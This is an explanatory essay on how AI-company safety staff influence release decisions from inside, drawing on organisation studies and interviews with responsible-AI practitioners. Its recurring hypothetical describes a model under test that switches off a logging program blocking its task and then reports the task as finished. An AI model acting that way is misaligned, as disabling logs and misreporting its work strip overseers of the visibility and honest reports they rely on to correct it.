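# How safety staff advance safety aims inside AI developers without open conflict

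## What quiet influence means and where safety staff sit in an AI company

Safety staff are employees who work to reduce the harm their company's AI systems may do. Some do this formally, as evaluators, alignment researchers or policy specialists, and others have taken it on themselves. Quiet influence is what they do to make the systems safer while staying at the company and not openly opposing it. They bring problems to managers, change what a project studies or tests, write safety steps into the release process, and occasionally decline or delay work. Open conflict means public or declared opposition to the employer, such as open letters, protest resignations, leaks and strikes. The main ideas for describing quiet influence come from organisation studies, economics and political anthropology, and most of them predate today's AI industry.

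Suppose a researcher is testing a new model two weeks before its launch. She works at a frontier developer, a company that trains models at or near the highest capability available. In a small share of test runs, the model switches off a logging program that blocks its task, then reports the task as finished. She repeats the test and gets the same result, but she cannot tell how often this would happen in real use. Her manager runs a team of evaluators. The product organisation sets the launch date, and a handful of executives, whom she has met perhaps twice, decide whether to release the model. She has no authority to stop the release, but she has a test result, the job of writing it up, and some acquaintance with the people who will read it.

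### From training to release

AI companies follow fairly similar steps to release a model, though the names and order of the steps vary. During training, research leads choose the design and the data, and executives approve the computing budget. After the main training run, which can last months, other teams train the model further to follow instructions and refuse dangerous requests. Safety researchers contribute methods and data at this stage. Their suggestions are easy to adopt then because few people have committed to a release date.

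Evaluation overlaps with the last part of training. Evaluators measure dangerous capabilities, such as the ability to help build weapons or break into computer systems, and look for unwanted behavior such as deception. Outside testers sometimes also get access. The head of the evaluation team usually chooses the tests, but whoever sets the launch schedule in effect decides how long the testers have.

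The results then go into a safety report. Decision-makers read an internal version, and the company publishes another, called a system card or model card. Safety staff draft much of the text, while managers, lawyers and communications staff edit it.

A review group typically recommends whether to release a model, and senior executives accept or reject the recommendation. OpenAI's April 2025 Preparedness Framework assigned recommendations to an internal Safety Advisory Group and the decision to the company's leadership, overseen by a board committee. The 2024 and 2025 versions of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy left the corresponding decision to the chief executive and a designated Responsible Scaling Officer. Both documents are safety frameworks, a developer's published rules on which capabilities require which tests and safeguards. A release gate is a check that a model must pass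 before deployment.

During deployment, product teams choose who gets the model and how fast. Monitoring staff watch for misuse and can propose tightening limits or withdrawing the model. Companies often let their own employees use a new model before the public does, so some deployment may come before the formal release decision.

Outsiders know this path mainly from the developers' own policies and safety reports. These describe how the company intends the procedure to run, and practice can differ, a gap that organisation scholars call decoupling. Even under the written procedure, the researcher in the example is two or three steps below whoever makes the decision. She controls the finding and its first wording, but each person above her can shorten it, file it as a known limitation, or pass it on with a recommendation to wait.

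### Issue selling

Jane Dutton and Susan Ashford, two scholars of organisations, called what she has to do next "issue selling" in a 1993 article, *Selling Issues to Top Management*. They used the term for people's attempts to affect what others in the organisation pay attention to and how they understand it. They argued that top managers can attend to only a few matters at a time, so someone lower down has to make a matter visible and frame it before it can enter the company's plans. Dutton and Ashford had middle managers in mind. Their article was theoretical and drew on existing research on upward influence, the impressions people make at work and how social problems win public attention.

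MIT Sloan Management Review's *Issue Selling in the Organization* summarises an August 2001 study in which researchers asked 42 mid-level managers at a nonprofit hospital to describe times they had tried to draw top managers' attention to an issue. The researchers defined an issue as any event, development or trend that could affect the hospital's performance.

That definition fits a hospital better than the logging problem. A hospital manager who warns of falling admissions wants the same thing as the director who hears the warning. A safety researcher may be warning of a harm that would fall mostly on people outside the company and might never appear in its results. She can still sell the issue, but she first has to connect it to something her superiors already track.

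### Tempered radicalism

Some safety staff hold a commitment that their company's culture does not share, or shares only until it requires a sacrifice. Meyerson and Scully (1995), in *Crossroads Tempered Radicalism and the Politics of Ambivalence and Change*, called such people tempered radicals. Tempered radicals identify with and are committed to their organisation, but they are also committed to a cause, community or ideology that differs fundamentally from the organisation's dominant culture and may be at odds with it. Both commitments have to be real, so the term excludes people who care only about the cause or only about the firm.

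Meyerson and Scully worked from interviews, conversations, personal reflections and archival reports. Meyerson (2004), in *The Tempered Radicals*, traces the idea to 30 interviews with people in many occupations, including academics, neurosurgeons, corporate executives and secretaries. From 1995 she interviewed 182 people in three companies and 56 other professionals who described themselves as change agents. Much of the early writing concerns women and others who did not fit the culture of their workplace. CGO Insights' *Tempered Radicalism*, a briefing on workplace equity, contrasts the approach with leaving, staying silent and assimilating. The approach's main hazard, according to the briefing, is ambivalence, because people find it uncomfortable to hold two loyalties and often resolve this by quitting or by coming to think like everyone around them.

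Meyerson's fullest case comes from a technology company, Hewlett-Packard. In the late 1990s Barbara Waugh, who worked in its research laboratory, was organising an internal conference on environmental sustainability. Eight months into the planning, the company cancelled all conferences to save money. Waugh noticed that several of the speakers came from important customers, so she renamed the event a customer visit, removed the printed material that called it a conference, and let interested employees know they could attend. She could instead have obeyed, protested, or leaked something unflattering to the press. The event drew 150 people in September 1998. By 2004 an internal network on sustainability had about 500 members, and the company gave preference to suppliers with sound environmental practices.

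The story makes the idea vivid, but it is weak evidence that the method works. Waugh told it herself, Meyerson chose it as an example of success, and nobody knows what Hewlett-Packard would have done about sustainability without the meeting. Waugh also used a fair amount of disguise, which she called "smoke and mirrors". Doing the same would probably harm a safety researcher more, because her influence depends on colleagues believing what she reports.

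The label also does not fit every safety employee. When a developer's leaders say they are concerned about catastrophic risk, a researcher who shares that concern is in line with the official culture and may be at odds only with the habits of the people who ship products.

### Everyday resistance

The third term, James C. Scott's "everyday forms of resistance", comes from a much harsher setting. His *Weapons of the Weak* (1985) reports on fieldwork between 1978 and 1980 in a Malaysian rice-farming village of about seventy households, which he called Sedaka. Combine-harvesters had arrived in 1976 and eliminated two-thirds of the wage-earning opportunities for smallholders and landless labourers. The village's poor did not rebel, but they resisted through foot-dragging, false compliance, feigned ignorance, pilfering, desertion, slander, arson and sabotage.

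For Scott, these acts are alike in how people carry them out. They need little or no planning or coordination, rely on informal understandings, are often a kind of individual self-help, and avoid any direct symbolic confrontation with authority. A shorter article by Scott, *Everyday forms of peasant resistance*, illustrates the idea with pairs of acts that have much the same goal. Soldiers may desert one at a time or mutiny, and peasants may squat on plantation land piece by piece or invade it in public. In Sedaka, groups of women who transplanted rice tried to boycott the landowners who had first hired the machines, and somebody was stealing harvested rice at night, but nobody took public responsibility for either.

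Scott explained quiet resistance by peasants' circumstances, not by timidity. Peasants live scattered and find it hard to organise, but he thought it at least as likely that they choose quiet methods because they know they are being watched and have good reason to fear coercion. He also cautioned against romanticising these methods, which are unlikely to reduce exploitation more than marginally. On a large enough scale they can still wreck a policy, as when mass desertion helped to dissolve the Tsarist army in 1917.

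In an AI company, the term covers only small, undeclared acts of non-cooperation, such as delay, minimal compliance or avoiding a task, and excludes arson and sabotage. The villagers Scott studied were defending their own food and wages, and he thought this fusion of self-interest with resistance gave it its force. A well-paid engineer who works slowly on a feature she considers dangerous is acting for strangers, usually to the detriment of her own career, and without a community that regards evasion as normal. Her kind of resistance is therefore probably rarer and easier to wear down. A related but milder practice is soft resistance, in which employees use the company's own language and procedures to promote values at odds with business priorities.

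### Exit, voice and loyalty

The economist Albert Hirschman's distinction between voice and exit helps separate quiet influence from open conflict. *Exit, Voice and Loyalty* (1970) presented them as two responses to an organisation that is going wrong. *Exit, Voice, and the State* restated the choice: members can stay and voice their complaints in the hope of improving matters, or they can exit and take their business elsewhere. Loyal members are more inclined to stay and argue. Exit badly weakens voice when the most valuable members leave, because they would have argued best. A safety team that loses its most respected researcher therefore loses much of its influence with management.

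Quiet influence is mostly voice, but voice also includes open letters, so the scheme must also distinguish whether employees declare their opposition, and to whom. Exits can be public too. Hirschman remarked that the hippies of his day withdrew from society so spectacularly that their exit came close to voice, and a protest resignation works in the same way.

| Act | Stays or leaves | Opposition declared | Where it falls |
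|---|---|---|---|
| Memo to a manager, or a request for another test | Stays | No | Quiet influence |
| Slow or minimal work on a task | Stays | No | Quiet influence, but without voice |
| Private refusal of one's own assignment | Stays | To the manager only | Quiet influence, near the edge |
| Internal petition | Stays | Inside the company | Depends on what it asks |
| Confidential report to a regulator | Stays | Not to the employer | Neither |
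| Resignation without comment | Leaves | No | Exit without conflict |
| Protest resignation | Leaves | In public | Open conflict |

An internal petition is hard to classify as quiet influence or open opposition because many people sign it by name. If forty researchers jointly ask for two more weeks of testing before the release decision, they are selling an issue together. They are in open opposition if they condemn a decision the chief executive has already announced, even if the petition circulates only inside the company. A petition may also leak, so people who sign one should assume that a journalist could read it.

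A confidential report to a regulator is different from quiet influence, even though the employer may never learn of it, because the employee turns to an outside authority that can compel the company instead of trying to influence the company's own decisions. Reporting is sometimes the right choice, and it has its own legal protections and dangers. If the regulator opens an inquiry and managers guess the source, the report can lead to open conflict without any further action by the employee.

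### Two groups of safety staff

These ideas apply to two groups of people. The far more studied group is responsible-AI staff at large technology companies, who work on fairness, privacy, transparency and accountability in products that people already use. Many are responsible-AI advocates, employees who promote these aims on top of another job, such as engineering or design, in firms where AI is one business among several. Most of the systematic research on safety work inside companies consists of interviews with responsible-AI staff.

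Catastrophic-risk staff at frontier developers study much more severe harms, including models that help people make biological weapons, large-scale cyberattacks, and models that escape human control. Many do this full time. They tend to work closer to the people who train the model, which is the company's main product. Outsiders know about them largely from insiders' accounts and press reports. The groups overlap because some large technology companies are also frontier developers, and most frontier developers employ people who deal with ordinary product harms.

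Findings about position in the hierarchy should carry over fairly well. If advocates at a large firm struggle because they lack formal authority, rely on other teams' spare time and arrive after the launch date is fixed, an evaluator at a frontier developer who works under the same conditions will probably struggle too. These obstacles don't depend on whether the harm is a biased hiring tool or a model that disables its logs.

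Findings about which arguments succeed are much less safe to apply from one group to the other. A responsible-AI advocate can often point to user complaints, a newspaper story or a law that applies. A catastrophic-risk researcher usually has test results and a forecast, and a manager can dispute both without denying that anyone has suffered. But she may work for executives who have publicly said that the risk is real, an advantage that an advocate in an advertising business may lack. Success rates, career harms and typical allies in one group are therefore unreliable evidence about the other.

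Small gains may also be worth less in preventing model theft than in reducing discriminatory outputs. Meyerson recommended small wins partly because people can achieve them at little personal risk. Halving the number of discriminatory outputs removes roughly half of that harm, and the team can improve the product again later. Protection against model theft may be worth little until it is nearly complete, because a thief needs only one way in and the company cannot recall a stolen copy. So an interview study in which advocates describe steady partial progress does not show that the same pace would be enough at a frontier developer.

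The thinner record on frontier staff is probably also skewed towards open conflict. Scott complained that historians knew peasants mainly from their revolts, because officials recorded revolts but seldom foot-dragging. Press coverage of AI companies similarly favours resignations and leaks. An evaluator who persuaded her manager to add a test and hold a launch for a week has little reason to tell a reporter, and her employer may forbid it. An evaluator who tried the same thing, failed and stayed in her job is just as hard to find.

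## Judging whether the company can be moved from inside

The researcher who found the logging problem could write a memo, ask for a longer test or take her result to an executive. Before she chooses, she needs to know how her company treats such findings. Seven conditions matter most: support from leaders, goals and rewards that count safety work, formal authority, a budget, being able to speak up safely, stable teams, and being hard to replace. A company can claim to meet any of these conditions when it doesn't, and the people who make the claim often believe it.

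### Decoupling

The sociologists Meyer and Rowan argued in *Institutionalized Organizations* (1977) that organisations adopt many departments, policies and procedures because the outside world expects them. Having them brings legitimacy and resources, whether or not they help with the work. But following them strictly can make work less efficient, so organisations keep the formal structure and let daily work diverge from it, which Meyer and Rowan called decoupling.

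Signs of decoupling include vague goals, inspections that have become a formality, and missing data on results. In the paper's examples, schools play down measures of achievement and hospitals try to ignore cure rates. An AI company might similarly count completed evaluations but keep no record of what changed afterwards. Decoupled organisations also value people who get along with others, because the formal rules would produce contradictions if followed strictly, so staff have to work things out informally.

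This can happen without anyone lying. Meyer and Rowan thought that people in decoupled organisations assume everyone else is acting in good faith and doing the job properly, and overlook anomalies that would embarrass a colleague. An executive may sincerely believe that the evaluators would have stopped a dangerous launch, while the evaluators believe that the executive reads their reports closely.

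*Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (Ali, Christin and colleagues, 2023) applied the idea to technology companies and distinguished two kinds of gap. In the first, practice departs from policy, as when a safety framework requires a test and nobody runs it. In the second, staff follow the policy but it has little effect on the outcome, as when they run every test on schedule but no result would change the launch. Ali and colleagues thought AI ethics especially prone to this second gap, between means and ends, partly because the results of ethics work are hard to measure. To detect it, a new employee has to ask when a test result last changed a decision, because the written policies won't show it.

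### What to look for

| Condition | Sign that it is present | Sign that it is only claimed |
|---|---|---|
| Leaders' support | Staff can name a product that an executive delayed or changed over a safety finding | Executives speak about safety often, but nobody can name such a case |
| Goals and rewards | Managers' targets include safety work, and people have won promotion for it | Staff do safety work on top of their jobs, and reviews count launches and usage |
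| Formal authority | A named group can hold a release, and product teams must answer its findings | Safety staff advise, and product teams may ignore them without giving a reason |
| Budget | The team controls its own staff time and computing | The team asks each product manager for spare time and money |
| Safety in speaking up | People who brought bad news still get good assignments a year later | Leaders invite challenge, but the people who offered it have left or lost influence |
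| Stable teams | Managers and partner teams stay in place long enough to keep their promises | Each reorganisation forces the team to argue old decisions again |
| Hard to replace | The company would lose months finding someone with the same skills | Managers call her invaluable, but a colleague could take over next week |

These signs are inferences, mainly from three studies of workers in related roles, and nobody has tested them as a checklist. Ali and colleagues interviewed 25 people, 21 of whom worked or had worked mainly on responsible AI, and spent about 40 hours observing talks, conferences and webinars. Rakova, Yang and colleagues (2021), in *Where Responsible AI meets Reality*, interviewed 26 practitioners from 19 organisations in late 2019. Smith, Luka and colleagues (2026), in *Guardrails versus Gatekeepers*, interviewed 25 American product managers who used generative AI at work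 or built it into products. They also surveyed 303 people in product-related jobs, just over half of them in the United States.

All three rely mainly on what people said about their own workplaces, and none was designed to study catastrophic-risk staff at frontier developers. Ali and colleagues contacted more than 150 people, many of whom declined because of non-disclosure agreements or legal advice, so their interviews may miss the companies where staff are least free to talk.

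### Support, rewards and authority

A product team's friendliness is a poor sign of its support. The people Ali and colleagues interviewed mostly described product teams as agreeable and willing to help, yet many of the interviewees' recommendations were not acted on. One former engineer said that sometimes no vice-president would defend the ethics team if it got in the way of a launch. A director at a large company, interviewed for contrast, said he had never needed to consult the fairness team and that ethical problems rarely surfaced because the company was well managed, although academics had repeatedly criticised the company and his part of its business for racially biased algorithms.

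Smith and colleagues tried to measure how much leaders' support matters. They asked survey respondents which of eight responsible-AI practices they had adopted and which conditions existed at their workplace, then compared the answers while controlling for firm size and industry. The odds of having adopted a given practice were 1.94 to 4.42 times as high among respondents who reported committed leaders. Among those who reported written policies on generative AI, the odds ranged from 2.20 times as high for audits to 14.44 times as high for adversarial testing, in which testers deliberately try to make a system misbehave.

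The paper's abstract describes some practices as "up to fourteen times more likely", which overstates the difference because the figure is a ratio of odds, not of probabilities. The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it does not happen. If 5% of people at firms without a policy carried out adversarial testing, multiplying their odds by 14.44 would give a probability of about 43%, or roughly nine times as high.

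The figures also do not show that writing a policy causes testing. A company that sets up a testing team may write the policy at the same time, and an employee who likes her employer may give generous answers to both sets of questions. Google funded the study, although its authors state that the views are their own. The survey does support the conclusion that practices needing money and colleagues are much rarer than those a person can manage alone. About 47% of respondents had considered or protected data privacy, 25% had audited a generative-AI tool, and 14% had done adversarial testing.

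Rewards help explain the difference. Clear incentives were associated with higher odds of six practices, including audits and bias testing, but showed no statistically significant link with protecting privacy or documenting data and models. A product manager can read a supplier's terms of service without being rewarded for it, but she is unlikely to delay a product without a reward. One person interviewed by Smith and colleagues explained that promotions depend on shipping, so anyone who stops a product from shipping also stops someone's promotion.

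Safety staff also have trouble getting credit for safety work in their own reviews. In Rakova and colleagues' study, 11 of 26 practitioners did their responsible-AI work as volunteers outside their official jobs, and 14 worked on it alone. Many volunteers on one team struggled to fit the work into their performance evaluations. An employee can quickly check which of her safety tasks would count by reading the criteria for her next promotion.

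Getting safety into the company's metrics is not enough. An intern told Ali and colleagues that his team had to prove the company would lose more money by leaving a harmful feature alone than by limiting it. He never saw evidence that strong, and the data systems did not help anyone collect it. Staff in this position can spend months measuring a harm while the product stays the same.

In the companies that Ali and colleagues' interviewees described, product managers usually had the authority and controlled the budget. Safety staff had to ask them for money to relabel data and for time to run a fairness evaluation. The staff met resistance mainly when their advice threatened the launch date, and teams often consulted them only after training the model. But the product managers who spoke to Smith and colleagues did not think they had so much power. They described themselves as guardrails that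 uphold standards set above them, and they looked to senior managers for ethical decisions. So a researcher who persuades the product manager may still not have the support of anyone with the authority to delay the launch.

Frequent reorganisation weakens whatever support exists. The same intern had three bosses in three months, and nobody could tell him which projects earlier teams had already tried. Safety staff without formal authority depend on personal relationships, so they can lose most of their influence in a day when the company reorganises. A reorganisation harms a team much less if the team's authority is attached to a role and its past decisions are written down.

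Rakova and colleagues offer a way to judge the conditions together. They sorted what practitioners told them into practices that were prevalent, emerging or still an aspiration:

| Question | Prevalent | Emerging | Aspirational |
|---|---|---|---|
| When does the company act? | After press coverage or pressure from regulators | After its own reviews find a problem | Before harm occurs, using methods that anticipate it |
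| What counts as success? | Revenue, clicks and user growth | Some company-wide measures of responsible AI | Effects on society, including in product teams' targets |
| Who is accountable? | Nobody clearly | Several teams, with routes to senior managers | Everyone involved, through the normal product process |
| How do people settle conflicts? | By personal values and private relationships | By company incentives, which are often too rigid | By the company's stated mission, turned into individual goals |

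Not every company progresses through these stages. Rakova and colleagues warned that some emerging practices lead away from what practitioners wanted. For instance, a firm that replaces informal judgment with fixed targets may discourage people from dealing with problems the targets leave out. A company can also be at different stages for different questions. The interviews predate the spread of generative AI, so they are better evidence of how these arrangements work than of how common they are now.

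Practitioners and others at a workshop the researchers ran added a stricter test of authority. Several of its 13 groups wanted people at many levels to be able to veto an AI system, and wanted no commercial consideration to override a veto. By that standard, a safety group whose recommendations executives can set aside has only a right to be heard, which is useful but much weaker than a veto.

### Who bears the risk of speaking up

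When a company has no procedure for stopping a product, somebody has to volunteer to try, and that person bears the risk. Ali and colleagues called this the individualisation of risk. One interviewee said that calling loudly for more brakes was risky because it "was not built into the process". Another, who had started his company's AI ethics work, left because he expected to find a problem near launch and have to tell the team to stop. He had no protection and thought people in his position were often too junior to make that decision.

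The risk was greatest for people from marginalised groups. According to Ali and colleagues, people who have experienced discrimination are often more invested in preventing it and feel more obliged to speak, but they may also meet more hostility when they do. Ayesha, the pseudonym of a woman of colour who had worked at several technology companies, said some professional criticism reminded her of white-supremacist posts online, yet she felt her position required her to answer it diplomatically. Many interviewees cited the danger by mentioning Timnit Gebru, a Black computer scientist whose departure from Google made headlines in 2020. Interviews cannot show how much more often such staff suffer retaliation, but they suggest that a team should not leave its most exposed member to deliver all the bad news.

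Amy Edmondson, a scholar of organisations, defines psychological safety as a shared belief that a team is safe for interpersonal risk-taking, such as admitting a mistake or questioning a plan. Her 1999 study of 51 work teams at a manufacturer found that teams with more psychological safety did more to learn from their work. A research review in *The Bridge*, a series from SIOP, a society of industrial psychologists, reports that people speak up more where they share a belief that it is acceptable. Because this belief belongs to a particular group, an evaluator may feel safe among fellow evaluators but have good reason to feel unsafe in the launch meeting.

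Whether employees speak up doesn't show how they are treated afterwards. *The Risks and Rewards of Speaking Up* (Burris, 2012) compared employees who challenge existing practices with those who defend them. The Institute for PR's research summary, *Upward Communication*, describes three studies. In 281 restaurants, employees who challenged existing practices more often received poor performance ratings. In an experiment, 45 business students and working professionals playing managers saw challengers as less loyal and more threatening, rated them lower and were less willing to adopt their ideas. Another experiment, with 51 teams of four undergraduates, also linked challenging existing practices to lower ratings and less support for the ideas.

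Restaurants and student exercises differ greatly from an AI company, where researchers expect to argue. FIU's *Are You Speaking Up and Being Heard* describes a related, more encouraging study of 335 restaurant general managers, in which Burris and colleagues found that employees who speak up are generally seen as better employees. Both findings could be true if managers welcome most suggestions but dislike the few that question their plans, such as a request to delay a launch.

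A safety concern warns of a loss, whereas most suggestions promise a gain. MacMillan (2020) describes the distinction between promotive voice, which points out opportunities, and prohibitive voice, which points out problems that could harm the organisation. A good relationship with the manager seems to protect such warnings less than one would expect. In Notre Dame's *Concerns often not offered or accepted in close employee-manager relationships, study shows*, a researcher says her team expected close relationships to make employees more willing to bring challenging messages and leaders more willing to hear them, but neither turned out to be true. An evaluator will therefore learn more from what happened to the last person who asked for a delay than from how well she gets on with her manager.

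### The bargaining power of scarce staff

Some employees can take more risks because the company would struggle to replace them. In *Activism by the AI Community*, Belfield (2020) used "bargaining power" to mean the ability to harm the other side if it fails to agree, and to withstand the harm to oneself. Belfield argued that AI researchers had plenty of it because demand for them exceeded supply and companies could not operate with minimal staff. A specialist with little industry experience could earn $300,000 to $500,000 a year. Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, said in 2019 that "researchers individually have a lot of power" and could use soft influence.

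Most of Belfield's examples involved open letters and a walkout, but the same power can work without a declared threat. If a manager knows that a researcher could join a rival next month, he has a reason to listen to her. In a small British survey that Belfield cited, 16% of respondents who worked in AI had left a company over products they thought might harm society, compared with 5% of all technology workers. However, few technology workers belonged to unions, and non-disclosure agreements limited what they could say even after leaving.

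Belfield's evidence on the labour market is more than six years old. He expected the supply of researchers to grow, but warned that demand might grow just as fast. He noted that a doctorate in machine learning takes about four years in Britain and six in the United States, so students who started when he wrote have had time to finish. Demand for the very top researchers seems to have grown faster than supply. In June 2025 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that Meta had offered some of his staff signing bonuses of $100 million. Altman was complaining about a competitor, and even if he was right, such offers are weak evidence of demand for ordinary evaluators. AI systems that write code and run experiments could make many employees easier to replace while raising the value of the few who direct the work.

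The power that comes from being able to resign belongs mainly to people whose absence would slow the product. An engineer who keeps a large training run going can delay it by resigning, but an evaluator's resignation may remove an obstacle. Contractors have even less power, as do employees whose visas or unvested shares depend on staying. The people most exposed to retaliation are not necessarily the hardest to replace. A team can partly correct for this by having its hardest-to-replace member raise the most unwelcome finding.

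Being hard to replace also gives an employee no influence over matters she never hears about, and it stops helping once managers conclude that she will never leave. But if she mentions a rival's offer every time she loses an argument, they will start preparing for her departure.

### Whether responsible employees make a responsible company

Many people inside AI companies care about safety, and they can help a company act responsibly because employees write the tests and make the launch decisions. About 80% of Smith and colleagues' respondents reported at least one responsible practice, even though many complained of unclear expectations or weak incentives. But even a company with many such employees may not act responsibly, because its decisions can differ from what nearly all its employees would want, for several reasons.

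Ethical questions can go undecided even when everyone acts in good faith, because people assume that someone else has checked. Engineers and designers in earlier research thought product managers decided these questions, while product managers told Smith and colleagues that they relied on specialist teams and senior managers. One product manager said he trusted that his colleagues had already approved a tool as responsible.

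Warnings also lose urgency as they move up through management. Suppose the logging result has to pass through three managers, each with an 80% chance of passing it on with its urgency intact. If their choices are independent, the executives receive the full warning only about half the time (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.512).

An engineer who declines to work on a dangerous feature damages her career, and the company can give the task to someone else. If thirty engineers declined, that might stop the feature, but none of them knows whether the other twenty-nine would join, so all thirty may build something they each oppose. The people who object most may also leave or never apply, which makes the remaining staff less likely to object.

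Competition can lead careful people to accept risks they dislike. An employee may think her company should stay ahead because a less careful rival would otherwise take its place. Staff at four companies can all reason this way and push ahead, though at most one can be the most careful company.

Responsible employees can make a company more responsible if its procedures collect their judgments and require someone to act on them, but their presence alone isn't enough. A few of the people Ali and colleagues interviewed worked at companies that required an impact assessment at the start of each project and sent sensitive uses to a committee. Smith and colleagues cite Sloane and Zakrzewski's 2022 study of German start-ups, where ethical practices succeeded when staff treated them as both a personal and a shared duty. Those firms drew on a German tradition of group decision-making in companies,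 and Smith and colleagues caution that companies elsewhere may not share it.

### Two teams with the same finding

Imagine that two teams at different frontier developers discover the logging problem two weeks before a launch.

Team A has eight evaluators, its own computing budget and the same manager it had two years ago. The team's head sits on the release review group, which must answer every serious finding in writing. Last year the chief executive delayed a launch by three weeks because of the team's work, and two members were later promoted for it. None of the eight is well known, and the company could replace any of them within a few months.

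Team B has four members, who test models on top of their engineering jobs and borrow computing power from the training team. They have had three managers in a year. Executives often speak about safety, but nobody can name a launch that changed because of it, and the last person who asked for a delay got a poor review and left. However, one member designed part of the training system, and two rival companies have tried to hire her.

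Team A should use the formal route. It should file the finding, state how many more runs it needs to estimate how often the behaviour occurs, and ask the review group to hold the release until those runs are complete. The team's members are replaceable, but that matters little because the team has a recognised right to make the request. A private appeal to the chief executive might also work, but it would teach product managers to do the same.

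The same request from Team B would probably fail. Nobody has to answer it, and the person who signed it would take most of the risk. Team B should start with work that doesn't need permission, such as rerunning the test on a small sample and recording the result where the next manager will find it. The engineer rival companies want to hire should then take the result to the head of training, who depends on her. She should ask for a change that takes days, such as removing the model's access to the logging controls before launch, and she doesn't need to mention the rivals.

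Team B's plan would not change the launch date or establish how often the behaviour occurs. That may be acceptable if the likely harm is small or reversible. If the team believes the model could do severe damage, it should not treat a modest fix obtained through one well-placed colleague as enough. Team A's position can also get worse without any announcement. If the review group overrides two serious findings in a row and gives no written reasons, Team A has little real authority and should plan as Team B does.

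## Framing a safety problem so that decision-makers act on it

Both teams with the logging result still have to explain it to someone who can act on it. The head of training and the release review group know far less about the test than the evaluators do, and they may give it only a few minutes. The evaluators have to state the problem, show that it applies to this product, connect it to a goal their listeners already have, and propose a next step and say what it would require. They can fail to persuade a listener at any of these points. For instance, a product manager may agree that AI systems can do harm but still believe that hers can't.

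For *RAI Advocacy* (2025), Duran, Passi and Vorvoreanu interviewed 22 self-described responsible-AI advocates, all but two of them at large multinational technology companies. Eight had responsible AI in their job descriptions, six trained or advised product teams as volunteers, and eight raised concerns in the course of other work. The researchers identified fourteen strategies in 184 interview excerpts and grouped the strategies under five challenges.

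| Challenge | Strategies |
|---|---|
| People are unaware of responsible AI | Speak up when a relevant topic arises; use real or hypothetical examples; build an audience and adapt to it |
| People don't see how it applies to their case | Show its business value; use existing policies and practices; use existing beliefs and values |
| People see advocates as opponents | Adopt a partner's tone; point out shared goals; avoid responsible-AI vocabulary; talk through how a risk would play out |
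| Nobody is sure whether a product raises a concern | Gather views from people with different expertise; present concerns in short, concrete formats |
| Nobody is sure how to deal with the concern | Accept small gains and compromises; draw on personal networks |

The interviewees said they used these tactics, but the researchers did not interview the managers they were trying to persuade or check whether any product changed, so the list can't be used to rank them by success. Two of the three authors work at Microsoft, as did 16 of the interviewees. Sharing an employer probably made the interviews franker, since many participants worried about confidentiality, but it also means that most of the evidence comes from one company. The six interviewees from other organisations described very similar problems.

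Two other research groups tried to measure the effects of framing, one with AI practitioners and the other with employees in general. None of the three projects set out to study staff who work on catastrophic risk at frontier developers.

### Stating the problem

A useful statement of a safety problem includes what the model did, under what conditions, how often, and how it would affect people. "In 6 of 400 runs, the model switched off the logging program and reported the task as finished" leaves much less to argue about than "The model is deceptive", because people can disagree over what counts as deceptive.

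The statement also has to be clear when its author isn't there to explain it. One advocate told Duran and colleagues that sympathetic coworkers can't pass a message on unless they have something concrete to share, such as a single page, a few slides or a recording. Another sometimes spent an afternoon writing a page for one team, because the team came back with more questions when given general company guidance. A page written for the decision at hand should also lose less of its meaning than a conversation would as it passes through several managers.

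One advocate showed executives a table of maturity levels based on "crawl, walk, run", a management scheme in which an organisation progresses from basic to advanced ability at a task. All 50 rows were red and marked "crawl". By the advocate's account, the executives were taken aback and asked for the rows to reach "walk". The advocate then told them how long that would take and how many people it would need.

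The table probably worked because it presented an unfamiliar ethical question as poor performance on a familiar scale, and executives respond to poor performance by asking for a plan. The format works less well for severe risks, because fifty rows of equal size make the problems look equally serious. A company could move 45 easy rows to "walk" while neglecting protection against model theft. An evaluator who borrows the format should add a column for the worst plausible outcome and sort the rows by it.

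Advocates also used examples. One described past failures that had embarrassed the company, explained how staff had dealt with them, and offered to help the next team avoid the same trouble. Some used examples from their own lives, which could move an audience but also left the advocates exposed. One advocate had prepared a business argument about what customers wanted, but an executive kept turning the discussion back to race and heard the presentation as an accusation that the technology was racist.

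Numbers can make a problem easier to grasp, and one advocate preferred showing a falling trend in harm to asking people to imagine how bad things might have been. But managers sometimes want numbers that nobody can supply. Another advocate's boss expected sustainability research proposals to include how much carbon the work would remove. Safety staff who forecast rare events will face similar demands, and a clearly labeled estimate is better than an invented precise figure that a critic can later discredit.

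### Showing that it applies to this product

The research for *I Don't Think RAI Applies to My Model* (Nahar, Yang and colleagues, 2026) began with observations of a technology organisation whose governance team had already provided templates, training and coaching. Data scientists there did the minimum or ignored the process. The 2025 version of the paper describes a data scientist who, when asked about possible responsible AI (RAI) concerns, immediately said the project had none. Another team filled in its assessment afterwards, and only to show clients that it had complied. The researchers suspected that news coverage had taught people to equate such concerns with race and gender, and that people whose projects involved neither therefore felt exempt.

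They responded with "sticky stories", short accounts of surprising and severe harm that the listener's own system might cause. In one, software that schedules elevator repairs learns that few people use the accessible elevator and keeps putting off its maintenance. The elevator eventually breaks down, and the one employee who depends on it is trapped for hours. A system built on a language model wrote the stories from a description of each person's project.

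The researchers tested the stories on 29 practitioners, most of whom had no strong prior commitment to responsible AI. Each participant looked for possible harms in their own project, first without stories and then with them. In the second round, some read the tailored stories, while others read plainer ones that a language model had written from a simple prompt.

| Average per participant | Plain stories | Tailored stories |
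|---|---|---|
| Minutes in the first round, without stories | 7.5 | 5.4 |
| Minutes in the second round, with stories | 8.3 | 16.6 |
| New categories of harm in the second round | 0.31 | 1.38 |
| New subcategories of harm in the second round | 0.54 | 1.88 |

The differences are large. The type of story explained 33% of the variation in second-round time that the other factors in the analysis left unexplained (partial eta squared). On the same measure, the 2025 version gives 49% for the number of harm categories. The claim in the 2026 version's introduction that people who saw tailored stories spent "10 times more" time is misleading, because they spent twice as long in the second round as the others did.

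Several features of the design probably make the tailored stories look more effective than they are. Participants could ask for up to three extra stories, and one of them spent 31 minutes working through five, so part of the added time went on reading. The researchers also drew the harm types for their stories partly from the classification they later used to count categories, so a participant could score well by repeating a category the story had suggested. Nahar and colleagues themselves point out that everyone did the round without stories first, so practice or tiredness may have affected the second round.

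Another limitation is that the study measured engagement rather than decisions. Only nine participants answered a follow-up survey two months later. The six who had read tailored stories described changes such as stricter data checks, while the other three reported nothing concrete. People who had changed something had more reason to reply, and Nahar and colleagues did not claim that nine answers were conclusive.

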